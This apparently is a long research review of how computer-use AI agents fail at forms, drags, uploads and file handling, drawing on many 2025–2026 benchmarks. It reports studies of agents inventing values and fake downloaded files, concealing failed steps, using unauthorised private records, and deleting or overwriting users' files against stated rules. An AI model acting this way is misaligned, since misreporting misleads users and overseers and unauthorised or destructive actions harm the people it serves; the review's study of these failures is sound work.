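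In a second version, the shape moved by a multiple of the pointer's movement. The multiple varied between trials, and the agent could discover it only by moving the pointer and looking at the result. The view also shifted with the pointer. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 2% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in none. This control is stranger than those on most websites, but like the meter, it requires the agent to make a small movement, measure its effect and adjust the next one.

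Lu and colleagues propose separate commands for moving the pointer, pressing the button and releasing it, with a new screenshot after each. A small model trained on demonstrations of these commands completed 41.3% of the difficult drags, while a version trained with single-action drags completed none. Further training by trial and error raised the first model's success rate to 92.0%. The training and test tasks were of the same kinds, so it isn't clear how well the skill would carry over to an unfamiliar website.

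Agents also need to use the separate commands well. Some of the frontier agents held the button down and checked the result, but they did not reliably correct their mistakes. In a related test of rotating part of a picture, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reached the right position and then kept moving. Adding two sentences to its instructions, which told it to explore first and warned it that the view would move, raised its score on 50 of the difficult drags from 1 to 11.

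### Sorting the failures

Guan and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause in two ways. They used a program to apply fixed rules to the logs of 8,864 failed runs from five models, and they used GPT-5.4 to read the logs and screenshots of 2,752 failed runs from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| What went wrong | Fixed rules, five models | GPT-5.4's reading, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Moved a slider or meter to the wrong value | 20.2% | – |
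| Lost a temporary state, such as an open menu or selected text | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Did not commit the change | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Used the wrong target, or the wrong copy of a repeated control | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repeated itself, with no clearer cause | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Did not follow the procedure the control needs | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Could not carry out a drag | 4.3% | – |
| Chose the wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
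| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The two columns differ partly because they cover different models and partly because GPT-5.4's list of categories had no entry for sliders or dragging. GPT-5.4 had to put those failures in other categories, which inflates those rows. The rules have the opposite bias because they assign a default cause based on the type of control, so a failed slider run counts as a slider error unless the log shows another cause. The 20.2% therefore partly reflects how many slider tasks the benchmark contains.

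The labels for individual runs are also debatable. Guan and colleagues wrote detailed accounts of 20 failures and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, try to refute them, which changed the category of five. The ranking of causes is therefore unreliable, but lost temporary states, missing commits and wrong targets each account for at least a tenth of failures under both methods.

Agents usually loop because they are stuck on something else. An agent that can't set a slider keeps nudging it, and one that has lost a menu keeps reopening it. Counting every run that ended with the agent repeating itself makes looping look like a much bigger problem, at 55.8% of the failures in the first column, but these runs are spread across all the categories and make up roughly half to two thirds of each.

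In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to rearrange a column of cards to match a picture. It misread the picture, decided that the cards were already in the right order, and spent all 20 turns repeating that it had finished. It never tried to drag a card. A harness that detected the repetition could have ended the run sooner, but it would not have corrected the agent's misreading of the picture.

### How small failures add up

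A long form can require many controls, and the agent has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

By the same arithmetic, an agent needs to succeed about 98.9% of the time at each step to have an 80% chance of completing 20 steps.

Steps are independent if success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at another, but on a real form it often does. If all five steps use the same kind of date picker, an agent that can operate one can probably operate the rest, and the overall chance could be as high as 80%. But an early mistake may also make later steps harder. The 33% illustrates how errors accumulate, but Guan and colleagues have not yet tested how well their scores predict success on longer tasks.

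On UI-CUBE, UiPath's agent with GPT-5 passed 84.8% of the simple tasks and 19.4% of the complex ones. Cristescu and colleagues argue that this drop reveals basic weaknesses in memory and planning, because people's scores fell much less. But small differences in reliability also grow with the length of a task. The complex tasks took people about seven times as many steps. If each were equivalent to about seven independent simple tasks, the agent would pass about 30%, so accumulated errors could explain most of the drop. By the same rough calculation, people would pass about 85%, but they passed 61.2%, so the complex tasks must have been harder in other ways too.

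### Drafts mistaken for results

Even when an agent eventually gets a control to work, the extra attempts use up some of its limited steps. The commit action usually comes last, so it is the action most likely to be missed if the agent runs out of steps.

Kerboua and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi 3.1 Pro, working in OpenCode, had to create a sales order in ERPNext, a business management program. It collected the order and contact details from two other applications and prepared the order, but reached the 50-step limit before saving it. The final screenshot showed the order still marked "Not Saved".

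Only 92 of the five coding agents' 633 failed runs reached the step limit, while 375 earned partial credit, meaning that the agent had met at least one of the task's criteria. Typical examples included records that agents had prepared but not saved, although Kerboua and colleagues don't count these separately.

A test that compared the values on the screen with the user's request might pass the unsaved order, because a draft can contain all the right details. A test of the committed end state would fail it, because the order isn't in ERPNext's stored records. For the Invoices task, the end-state test checks which filters are in force after Apply, so choosing Late and EUR in the menus isn't enough to pass. Clicking Save doesn't prove that the order was saved, since the program may respond by opening another dialog that needs an answer.

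A harness can make a similar check while the agent is still working. The system in *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) lets the agent browse freely. When an action would change data, the system logs it as pending, carries it out, and reads the result back before recording the action as committed. If the result is wrong, the system allows a limited number of repairs.

A harness can catch unsaved work more easily than a change to the wrong thing. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-HARVEST*, used language models to study an agent's failed runs and rewrite its harness. The early rewrites dealt with failures that left a clear sign, such as repeated actions and unsaved files. After that, more and more of the remaining failures were actions that worked but affected the wrong object. On the page with three tables, a rule against finishing with unapplied filters would catch an agent that forgot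 to press Apply, but not one that filtered the wrong table, Payouts, and pressed Apply there.

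## Why do agents enter wrong values or leave forms incomplete?

An agent that can operate every control on a form still has to enter the right information. It can get the contents wrong in five ways, shown here on the railway's booking form:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The right value in the wrong field | The agent types the cardholder's surname into the passenger's surname box |
| The wrong format | It enters 4 March as 03/04, which a British form reads as 3 April |
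| A required field missed | It skips the phone number near the bottom of the page |
| A conditional field never revealed | It leaves "Do you have a railcard?" at No, so the box for the railcard number never appears |
| An invented value | The user gave no email address, so the agent makes one up |

The website catches some of these errors. Most sites reject a form with an empty required field, and many reject a phone number with too few digits. But 03/04 is a valid date whichever number is the month, and an invented email address looks like a real one. The site accepts both and confirms the booking, so the checks on stored records described earlier would find a booking with the wrong details.

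### Knowing the value but missing the field

*FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark dedicated to form-filling agents. It contains 25 web forms, including job applications, loan requests, insurance claims and bug reports, with 50 sets of information for each, giving 13,800 values to enter. The model receives a screenshot of the form and a source document, such as a CV or a prose description. It replies with all the clicks and typing for the page at once, and a program carries them out.

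Each field has two scores. The click score measures whether the model chose the right place on the screen. The value score measures whether the right value appeared anywhere in the model's output, even if it never reached the right field. The table shows both scores, in percent, for two of the six models.

| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro, click | Gemini 2.5 Pro, value | Qwen-VL-Max, click | Qwen-VL-Max, value |
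|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.6 | 97.1 |
| Drop-down list | 0.0 | 99.0 | 1.7 | 98.9 |
| Date | 0.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 98.6 |
| Checkbox | 0.0 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 91.8 |
| Radio button | 0.0 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Complete forms | 0.4 | 70.7 | 1.1 | 72.7 |

The models could usually extract the right date from the source document, but they never clicked in the right place to enter it. The test was harsh because the models had to specify click coordinates and plan every action on a page without seeing the effect of any click. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the value scores would probably be much lower if values counted only when entered in the correct field. Value scores fell as the number of fields increased.

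Agents have become much better at reaching the right field since then. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents on hospital paperwork. Working from screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.9% of the form-filling steps correctly with Anthropic's own computer-use tool. In the researchers' harness, the same model completed only 23.4%, so much of the improvement depends on the software around the model.

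Paper-style documents remain harder because they have no DOM or clickable fields. In *FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025), agents had to place text on a picture of a form. Claude Computer Use filled 21.1% of fields correctly, and most models without a special tool filled 3% or less. The car-loan forms averaged 88.6 fields on a page, so misplaced text often landed in another field. That causes two errors, because one field stays empty and the other contains two values.

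### The right intention, the wrong element

An agent that identifies a field by its element in the DOM doesn't have to aim at a point on the screen, but it can still choose the wrong element. *Finetuning LLMs for Automatic Form Interaction on Web-Browser in Selenium Testing Framework* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2025) studied this by giving language models the HTML of a form and asking for a script to fill it in using Selenium, a toolkit for automated website testing.

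On 133 real forms, 97.67% of GPT-4o's scripts were valid code, but only 50.38% ran without errors, and on average they filled 39.28% of the fields. The most common cause of errors was a correct intention, such as "fill in the email address", attached to the wrong element. Le and colleagues found several versions of this mistake:

- The script types into a container drawn around the box, which can't accept text.
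- It selects a hidden or disabled copy of the field.
- It clicks the first radio button in a group, whatever its label.
- It treats a custom drop-down list as a standard one, or the reverse.
- It fills in a field with the same name elsewhere on the page, such as in the header.

Typing into a container raises an error, which a harness can report to the model. Typing into the wrong text box is harder to catch because it may raise no error. For example, an agent might enter the email address in a newsletter box at the top of the page and leave the form's own email box empty.

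The 39.28% probably understates what an interactive agent would achieve, because the model wrote each script in a single reply and couldn't look at the page again. Le and colleagues' published prompt also limits the model to required fields, which would lower the score on any form with optional ones. Because the scripts entered dummy data, the score doesn't measure whether a model would have chosen the right values.

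Training Qwen2.5-14B on artificial forms raised the share of fields it filled from 77.97% to 86.38% on artificial forms, but only from 39.35% to 40.53% on real ones.

Agents make similar mistakes with spreadsheet forms. In *CRAFT*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that agents wrote into a neighbouring cell, chose the wrong one of several identical labels, or overwrote the label itself. Overwriting a label can cause further errors, because the agent may need it to place the next value. In a pilot study, moving the blank cell to a different side of its label changed the results substantially, although the information to enter was the same.

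### Fields that appear only after an answer

Some fields appear only after an earlier question is answered. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) gives the example of a student who answers that they are not a US citizen. The form may then hide the box for a Social Security number and show one for the type of visa. An agent that plans all its entries from the first view of the page won't include the visa field. To find it, the agent has to answer the citizenship question, capture the page again and look for new fields.

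In *CLAIRE*, published in September, Keerthana and Gupta (2026) tested six ways of filling in five types of healthcare form, including patient intake and insurance claims. Each method was tried with 1,000 artificial records on four versions of the form, giving 24,000 attempts in all. The versions changed the labels, internal identifiers or layout, but not the meaning.

CLAIRE, their own system, finds the visible fields, fills them from the record, looks for any new fields and checks the result against a set of rules. It relies on a schema, a machine-readable description of the form's fields, permitted values and dependencies. These are the results, in percent, for the 500 records without errors:

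| Method | Fields right | Conditional fields complete | Whole forms right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the visible labels | 78.4 | 51.8 | 15.0 |
| Match the internal identifiers | 70.5 | 51.8 | 38.9 |
| Use the schema, in a single step | 94.1 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| CLAIRE without the schema | 85.7 | 94.2 | 20.0 |
| CLAIRE | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The single-step method filled 94.1% of fields correctly but only 51.8% of whole forms. The second figure matches its score for conditional fields, which suggests that nearly every form it got wrong was missing a conditional field. The forms it got right probably didn't require any.

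Matching the visible labels filled 78.4% of fields correctly but only 15.0% of whole forms. It also left about 12% of required fields incomplete, so conditional fields accounted for only some of its failures.

### Errors in the source

An agent can copy a value exactly and still submit the wrong information if the source contains an error. Keerthana and Gupta made a second set of 500 records and added faults such as invalid provider numbers, reversed dates and negative amounts to three of the five form types. CLAIRE still got every form right. Without its validation step, it got only 50.0% of forms right, although 89.4% of the fields were correct. Removing validation made no difference on the clean records.

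CLAIRE used fixed rules to match the values and authorise every action, so its perfect scores don't show that a language model can do this. The software also called a small language model, but didn't use its answers to decide what to do. The forms were synthetic, and Keerthana and Gupta chose faults that their rules could detect. They also stored the correct value in each faulty record, so CLAIRE only had to look it up. An agent on an unfamiliar website wouldn't usually have the correction or the schema.

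In a separate test, Keerthana and Gupta had two small language models match the values to the fields themselves. Given only the visible labels, Qwen2.5-7B got 83.0% of fields and 26% of whole forms right on clean records. Given the schema and repeated rounds, it got 95.2% and 65% right. Current models would presumably do better.

### When the source has no answer

If a required value is missing, the agent should usually ask the user. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies what agents do: ask and wait, ask while continuing, make an assumption and flag it, make an assumption without flagging it, or silently leave something out. Unflagged assumptions and silent omissions are the most troublesome because the user has no reason to check.

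In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a job application to complete from a summary that lacked a required email address. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented an email address in every run, and every run failed. When the summary included it, Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro always succeeded.

In other tasks, agents more often looked for the missing value in private records that the user hadn't authorised them to use. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the type of field matters, because an email address is easier to guess than an order number. So an agent that stops inventing values may start disclosing private ones.

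Telling agents to use only the permitted sources and leave other fields blank did not work well. Unauthorised information still appeared in 77% of completed tasks, and the success rate dropped to 30%. Checking each field just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering success further. A check that traced every value to a permitted source should also catch an invented email address, which would have no such source.

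Required fields can lead a model to invent answers. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models questions that the provided material didn't answer, such as how people had reacted to a post when the replies weren't shown. When GPT-5.5 could answer in prose, it invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a required field, it invented one in all 40 trials. When every field also allowed "insufficient evidence", it never invented one. That option helped much less with the nine small open-weight models, which still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials.

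The type of field mattered too. For support calls with no transcript, GPT-5.5 always picked a customer mood from a fixed list, but it never invented a quotation. It could write "no quote available" in the text field, but the list had no equivalent option. A required drop-down list without a "not known" option may have the same effect on a website, but Usman tested structured data rather than web pages.

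A model that is honest in one setting may not be in another. In all 40 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields about the post, but it was one of the models that invented email addresses in Cheong and colleagues' study.

Developers can train agents to ask users for missing information. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generated practice runs in which a simulated user could supply missing details, and removed runs where the agent had made up personal details. On each page, their agent is meant to fill in what the user has provided and ask for any missing required values. It is also meant to ask permission before submitting, unless the user has already given it. The largest version scored 72.3% on the live-site tasks of Online-Mind2Web, but that score doesn't measure how reliably the agent asks for missing information or permission.

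### Why field accuracy flatters an agent

Users care whether the whole form is right. An insurer may reject a claim with 19 correct fields and a wrong policy number, but the claim would get a field-level score of 95%. The next table compares scores for parts of a task with scores for the whole task.

| Test and system | Parts right | Whole task or form right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital paperwork (Bedi and colleagues)** | | |
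| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's computer-use tool | 82.8% | 26.7% |
| **Healthcare forms, clean records (Keerthana and Gupta)** | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with the schema | 92.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the schema | 95.2% | 65% |
| **Spreadsheets filled from several files (Gu and colleagues)** | | |
| CRAFT with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 43.3% |
| CRAFT with GPT-5.4 mini | 60.7% | 9.5% |

Ranking systems by field accuracy can even put them in the wrong order. The larger Qwen model got more fields right than the smaller one but got fewer whole forms right. The two versions of CRAFT differed by only 6 points on individual entries, but one completed more than four times as many forms as the other.

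The gap between field accuracy and the share of forms filled in correctly depends on how errors are spread across forms. If two agents fill in the same set of forms, and one makes ten mistakes on a single form while the other makes one mistake on each of ten forms, their field accuracy is the same, but the second agent gets ten forms wrong instead of one.

HealthAdminBench shows a similar gap on longer jobs. For this benchmark, Bedi and colleagues built copies of a hospital records system, two insurers' portals and a fax system. The 135 tasks contain 1,698 subtasks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask. One task is to find a patient's diagnosis code and provider number in the records, request the insurer's approval through its portal and record the result. Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's tool completed the most tasks, 36.3%, although GPT-5.4 passed the most subtasks.

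Tasks averaged 12.6 subtasks, so an agent with an independent 82.8% chance of passing each subtask would complete about 9% of tasks. GPT-5.4 completed nearly 27%, so its errors must have clustered in certain tasks. Some errors occurred when the agent needed information it had seen earlier but hadn't written down, or hadn't known it would need. People go back for such details, but the agents rarely did. Other errors occurred when attaching documents, which the next section covers.

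However, the low task scores shouldn't be blamed mainly on forms. Only about a third of the tasks include a form-filling subtask, and the best agents did better on these subtasks than on clinical judgements or final decisions.

Whole-form scores also have a weakness, because a form with one wrong optional answer gets the same zero as a blank form. It makes sense to report both whole-form and per-field scores, and to list separately the fields where an error would cause real harm.

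### What a sound test contains

The test should compare the values the agent actually submits with an answer key. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this on live websites by intercepting the final request before it reaches the server. A model judge then compares the request's contents with what a person submitted for the same task. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, though some failures came from bot detection rather than wrong values.

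The key should also specify which formats are acceptable and which fields must stay empty. Gu and colleagues accept any equivalent way of writing a date, which is fair to the model, but a real site might reject some of them. Toles and colleagues don't score fields that should be blank, so an agent can't raise its score by doing nothing, but it also loses no marks for inventing a value in one of those fields. Gu and colleagues catch this error by including blanks when they judge whether a whole form is right.

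A test should include some records that trigger conditional fields and some that don't, or an agent could pass by treating every form the same way. It also needs faulty source records, because Keerthana and Gupta's validation step would have looked useless if they had used only clean ones.

Some tests should require the agent to stop and ask. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the agent should request an updated certificate instead of submitting an application that is likely to be rejected. Bedi and colleagues include orders that the agent should halt because a document is missing or invalid. These tests need to be paired with ordinary tasks, since an agent that always stopped would otherwise score perfectly. When Usman supplied the missing call transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so their earlier refusals weren't just general caution.

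## Why do uploads, downloads and saved documents go missing?

Unlike a click, which takes effect on a single page, a file has to travel between machines. Suppose the user also wants a railcard, and the railway requires a scan of a passport. Web pages can't browse the disk where the scan is stored, so the browser opens a window in which the user or the agent picks a file. The page then holds the chosen file and usually displays its name, but many sites don't send it to the railway until someone presses Submit.

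An agent may be able to see only one of these places:

| Where the file is | How an agent can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On the disk | List the folder or open the file | The scan is on the user's laptop, but the agent's browser runs on another machine |
| In the file window | Take a screenshot of the whole desktop | The window is outside the page, so the DOM doesn't include it |
| Attached to the page | Read the upload control | The agent attaches the scan but never submits it |
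| On the server | Open the site's list of received documents | The site rejects the file, or has the wrong one |

Clicking "Download ticket" may open the PDF in a new tab without saving it. If the download folder already contains a `ticket.pdf`, the browser may save the new one as `ticket (1).pdf`. An agent that then emails `ticket.pdf` to the user sends an old ticket.

### Thirty clicks on one file

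*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, at a task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks. The agent has to upload the documents listed on a mortgage portal's checklist.

One agent had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It opened each PDF in a viewer to read its dates, then spent about 95 steps on a login that the site kept rejecting. When it reached the upload window, it clicked the same file more than 30 times without selecting it, so it uploaded nothing.

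The other agent could run code, including JavaScript inside the Chrome tab. It read the checklist as text and listed the page's ten file inputs, the elements that hold files for upload. It attached the files to those inputs in one call and clicked Submit, without using the file window.

The case shows that the file window can be an avoidable obstacle, since the same model attached the files once it had another way to do so. But each setup was run only once, so the case doesn't show how often file windows stop agents. The agents also ran in different harnesses, and the first had already used many steps on the login. Agashe and colleagues don't report whether the submitted application contained the right documents, and they note that several of the runs they illustrate failed. If the second agent sent the wrong bank statement, the user might have been better off with no application.

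Results for the whole benchmark suggest that running code helps. Qwen3.8-27B completed 5.6% of the 108 tasks using only the screen, and 25.9% with code and a library of tools that another agent had written for it. On the 92 tasks not used to select the library, it scored 16.3% with code but no library and 23.9% with both. So running code and the change of harness together probably account for more of the gain than the specialised tools do.

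Saving a file can be as awkward as uploading one. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to crop a watermark out of a video and export the result as a file under 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). An agent with basic tools worked through the video editor's window and ran out of steps after 87 minutes, while still in the export settings. An agent with a tool for the editor's rendering engine produced a 1,008,198-byte file in less than half as many steps.

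### Wrong files and dead links

Agents sometimes click the wrong entry in a list of files and carry on working in whatever document opens. They may type data into it, then make the same mistake again or get stuck in a loop. No error message alerts them to the wrong file, because the typing itself works.

An agent can also find the right file but fail to pass it on. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 70 questions about US Treasury records, stored as 1,435 scanned PDFs in a replica of Dropbox, the file-storage service. The agents called tools directly instead of clicking through web pages. To read a scan, they had to get it from Dropbox to Reducto, a separate service that converts scans to text.

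Dropbox provides a download link that works only once and expires after 1 to 15 minutes. An agent can use the link to upload the file to Reducto and then refer to the uploaded copy as often as needed. If it passes Reducto the link itself, it needs a new link for every read.

| Model | Reads that used an uploaded copy | Attempts whose first read worked | Reducto calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
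| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.3 | 97.1 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.1 | 96.1 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.3 | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 78.7 | 15.3 | 36.3 |

Terra and Sonnet often passed the link and got many errors. GLM usually used uploaded copies but had the highest error rate of all ten, so the links don't explain all the errors. Reducto's documentation is partly to blame, because it lists a path on the agent's own disk as valid input for the upload tool. Reducto's server can't read that disk, and it rejected 411 such calls, including 225 from Grok 4.7 and 123 from GLM.

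When an upload failed, Grok often answered anyway. In 36 of its 210 attempts, it gave a figure (in one case 1234.56) before reading any page, and most of these figures were far off.

### Made but not delivered

Coding agents have their own disk, so they can create a file without putting it where the user wants it. Kerboua and colleagues describe a task that required six code files in MyDrive, a storage site modelled on Dropbox. GPT 6.1 Sol, working in Codex, wrote all six on its own disk but didn't get them all into MyDrive. It acknowledged in its final message that one was still missing.

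This is a single example, and the benchmark provides little evidence about uploads in general because the five coding agents called the browser's upload tool only 42 times across 1,500 runs.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In 422 of them the agent replies with a message, and in the other 58 it has to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The three best models all scored lower on the file tasks, by 4.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.2% for GPT-5.2 and 5.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are presumably percentage points.

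These drops don't show that file handling lowers scores, because the two groups contain different tasks and the file tasks may be harder. The sample is also small. Based on the published margins of error for all 480 tasks, a score on 58 tasks is uncertain by nine or ten points either way, which is more than any of the drops. A test that used the same tasks and changed only whether the agent answered in a message or a file would show whether file handling is the cause.

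### Made-up downloads

The agents described so far mostly failed to move a real file. Guo, Liu and colleagues reported in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (December 2025) that agents also invent files. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something essential was broken or missing. In 80 of these, the agent had to find a document online, save it under a given name and then do a second task, often one that depended on the document. The agent could search the web, read web pages and write files, but it had no download tool, and its tools for reading files returned errors.

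The document was real in half of the 80 tasks and didn't exist in the rest. GPT-5 judged whether each agent had reported the failed download and whether it had saved a made-up file in its place. An agent counted as honest if its reply or the file contained any hint that the content was synthetic. The table shows the percentage of runs for six of the models and the average for all 11.

| Model | Real document: failure not reported | Real document: made-up file | No such document: failure not reported | No such document: made-up file |
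|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0 | 5.0 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.5 | 17.5 | 60.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 92.5 | 42.5 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 97.5 | 35.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| Average of 11 models | 72.0 | 22.3 | 58.4 | 44.5 |

(The averages come from the 11 individual scores. For documents that didn't exist, Guo and colleagues print slightly higher averages, 60.7 and 45.0, which don't match those scores.)

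The 72.0% includes both agents that claimed a successful download and agents that went straight to the second task without mentioning the download. The made-up files are more serious, because the user has a document with the right name and no reason to doubt it. Some of the made-up files were medical records and policy reports.

GPT-5 still often wrote substitute files despite its zeros, but it labelled them as synthetic. OpenAI had trained it specifically to be less deceptive, which Guo and colleagues think explains the result. Yet when the document was real, GPT-5 failed to report the missing download in 72.5% of runs.

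Guo and colleagues changed the instructions for three of the models that did worst. When they removed the second task, the share of agents that stayed silent about the download fell from 90.0% to 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and from 90.0% to 76.3% for Kimi K2, but barely changed for GLM-4.5. Made-up files became slightly more common for two of the models and no rarer for the third. Removing hints about the document's contents made little difference.

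Explicitly telling the agent not to guess and to report anything abnormal worked better. Guo and colleagues tested this only on tasks where the agent had to read a file. It cut concealed failures from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM.

These rates cover only cases where the download was impossible, so they don't show how often a user would receive a made-up file. The models are also a year or more old, and they worked through code instead of a browser. The framework's standard instructions told agents "Don't give up!" Guo and colleagues consider this normal practice, but it may have discouraged some agents from admitting failure. Current models may well do better, though Grok's answers after failed uploads suggest that the problem persists.

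### Mistake or misreport?

Guo and colleagues call this behaviour "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their managers. Their definition compares the agent's final report $R_f$ with the record of what it actually did, $\tau$. Let $\Phi$ be 1 if the goal $g$ appears to have been met and 0 if not. Deception occurs when

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g),$$

that is, when the report describes a success and the record shows a failure.

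The definition is easy to apply, but it also covers honest mistakes. Suppose an agent picks the wrong PDF in the file window, sees a file name beside the upload button and reports that it has uploaded the passport. The inequality holds even though the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. Many of the false completions described earlier are probably honest mistakes too, especially those that followed a forged success message.

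One can tell the two apart by checking what information the agent had before it reported. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, the agent searched for a drug's dose, recorded "Dose found: None" in its log, and then gave the user a specific dose. An agent that writes a document itself and presents it as a download also has information that contradicts its report.

In another 40 tasks, the agent couldn't open the file the user had named, but the folder contained a readable file with a similar name. On average, the models answered from the other file without saying so in 53.6% of runs. The rate ranged from 2.5% for Llama 3.1 405B to 90.0% for GLM-4.5. These agents had received an error message about the right file, unlike an agent that answers from the wrong file because it clicked the wrong row in a list.

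An agent can do all this without intending to deceive. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents can easily treat a tool's error message as a minor setback. The right remedy depends on the failure. Direct access to file inputs would help an agent that can't use the file window, but it wouldn't stop an agent from inventing a document it couldn't download.

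### Comparing both ends

To find out whether a file arrived, a test needs to compare the original with what is at the destination. For the passport scan, it should check:

- **Name:** the file has the name the user or the site requires.
- **Content:** it is the same file. A program can compare a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do.
- **Location:** it is in the right account, and in the slot for proof of identity.
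- **Everything else:** the agent sent no other file, there or anywhere else.

Checking only the name would pass most of the made-up downloads, because the agents saved them under the requested names. A passport scan uploaded in the slot for proof of address would pass if the test checked only the content. Some sites shrink images or convert documents after upload, which changes the hash even if nothing is wrong, so the test has to compare the text or the picture instead.

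If the agent wrote the document itself, there is no original to compare it with. Kerboua and colleagues check such files against specific criteria. In one task, a file called "Client Meeting Update" must exist in the storage site's directory and state that the meeting has moved to next Thursday. If a task asks for a document that doesn't exist, the agent should produce no file and report that the document doesn't exist.

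Vidgen and colleagues compare snapshots of the agent's whole workspace from before and after the run, which also reveals files it saved in the wrong folder. Snapshots can't show whether the agent sent a copy of a file elsewhere, so the test also has to record what the browser sends. This record matters more when the agent can attach files directly, because it can then send any file it can read without opening a file-selection window where someone watching might notice the wrong name.

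## How do agents come to overwrite or delete files, and can the damage be undone?

An agent that can open and save a user's files can also destroy them, including files unrelated to its task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026) reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude later recovered them through Dropbox.

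### 290 reports of misuse

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of how agents misuse their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking permission.) It draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, excluding cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issue pages, where users report software faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11).

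They classed 158 reports as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (a demonstrated attack), and 83 as weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated harm). The next table covers the incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that lack the relevant information.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or wrongly changed files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
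| How did it react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly or not at all 40% |

The last 40% consists of 23% in which the user lost everything affected and 17% in which they lost part of it.

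Public reports probably overstate how often agents fail to notice damage and how often the loss is permanent, because a user whose agent notices its mistake and restores the file has little reason to complain online. The 83% is also unreliable, because people who never notice a missing file can't report it. The collection gives no rate per use, since nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

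The study covers coding agents, which have direct access to the disk and can run typed commands. An agent confined to a browser can't do most of this damage, although it can delete documents stored in a web application. The findings apply better to desktop agents, which also work on the user's own files and may run commands. A few of the reports already involve desktop apps, such as OpenAI's Codex app for Windows, which deleted more than 370 GB of one user's files outside the project folder.

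In another case, Anthropic's Cowork was working with documents stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage. The disk held only empty placeholders for them. Cowork copied the placeholders, which produced files with the right names but no contents, and then deleted the originals. This destroyed 110 sensitive legal documents.

### Why agents damage files

Agents often overwrite files because of how they edit them. Many harnesses offer one tool that changes part of a file and another that replaces the whole file. In several of the reports, an agent read only part of a long file and then replaced the whole file with that part, which deleted the rest. In others, the agent wrote a placeholder such as "rest of methods" in place of the unchanged text.

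Zhong and colleagues traced the causes of all 290 reports. The main causes on the model's side are below, and one report can have several.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | While reorganising a folder, the agent deleted years of teaching materials instead of archiving them |
| Scope too wide | 50 | Asked to delete the files it had created, it deleted all the project's code |
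| Instruction ignored | 38 | It discarded three days of work with a command that the user's rules prohibited |
| Instruction lost from a long session | 28 | It rewrote a project's history after the harness had shortened the conversation |
| Malformed command or other misuse of a tool | 27 | Faulty quotation marks in a command wiped an entire drive |

Hidden instructions contributed to another 21 reports.

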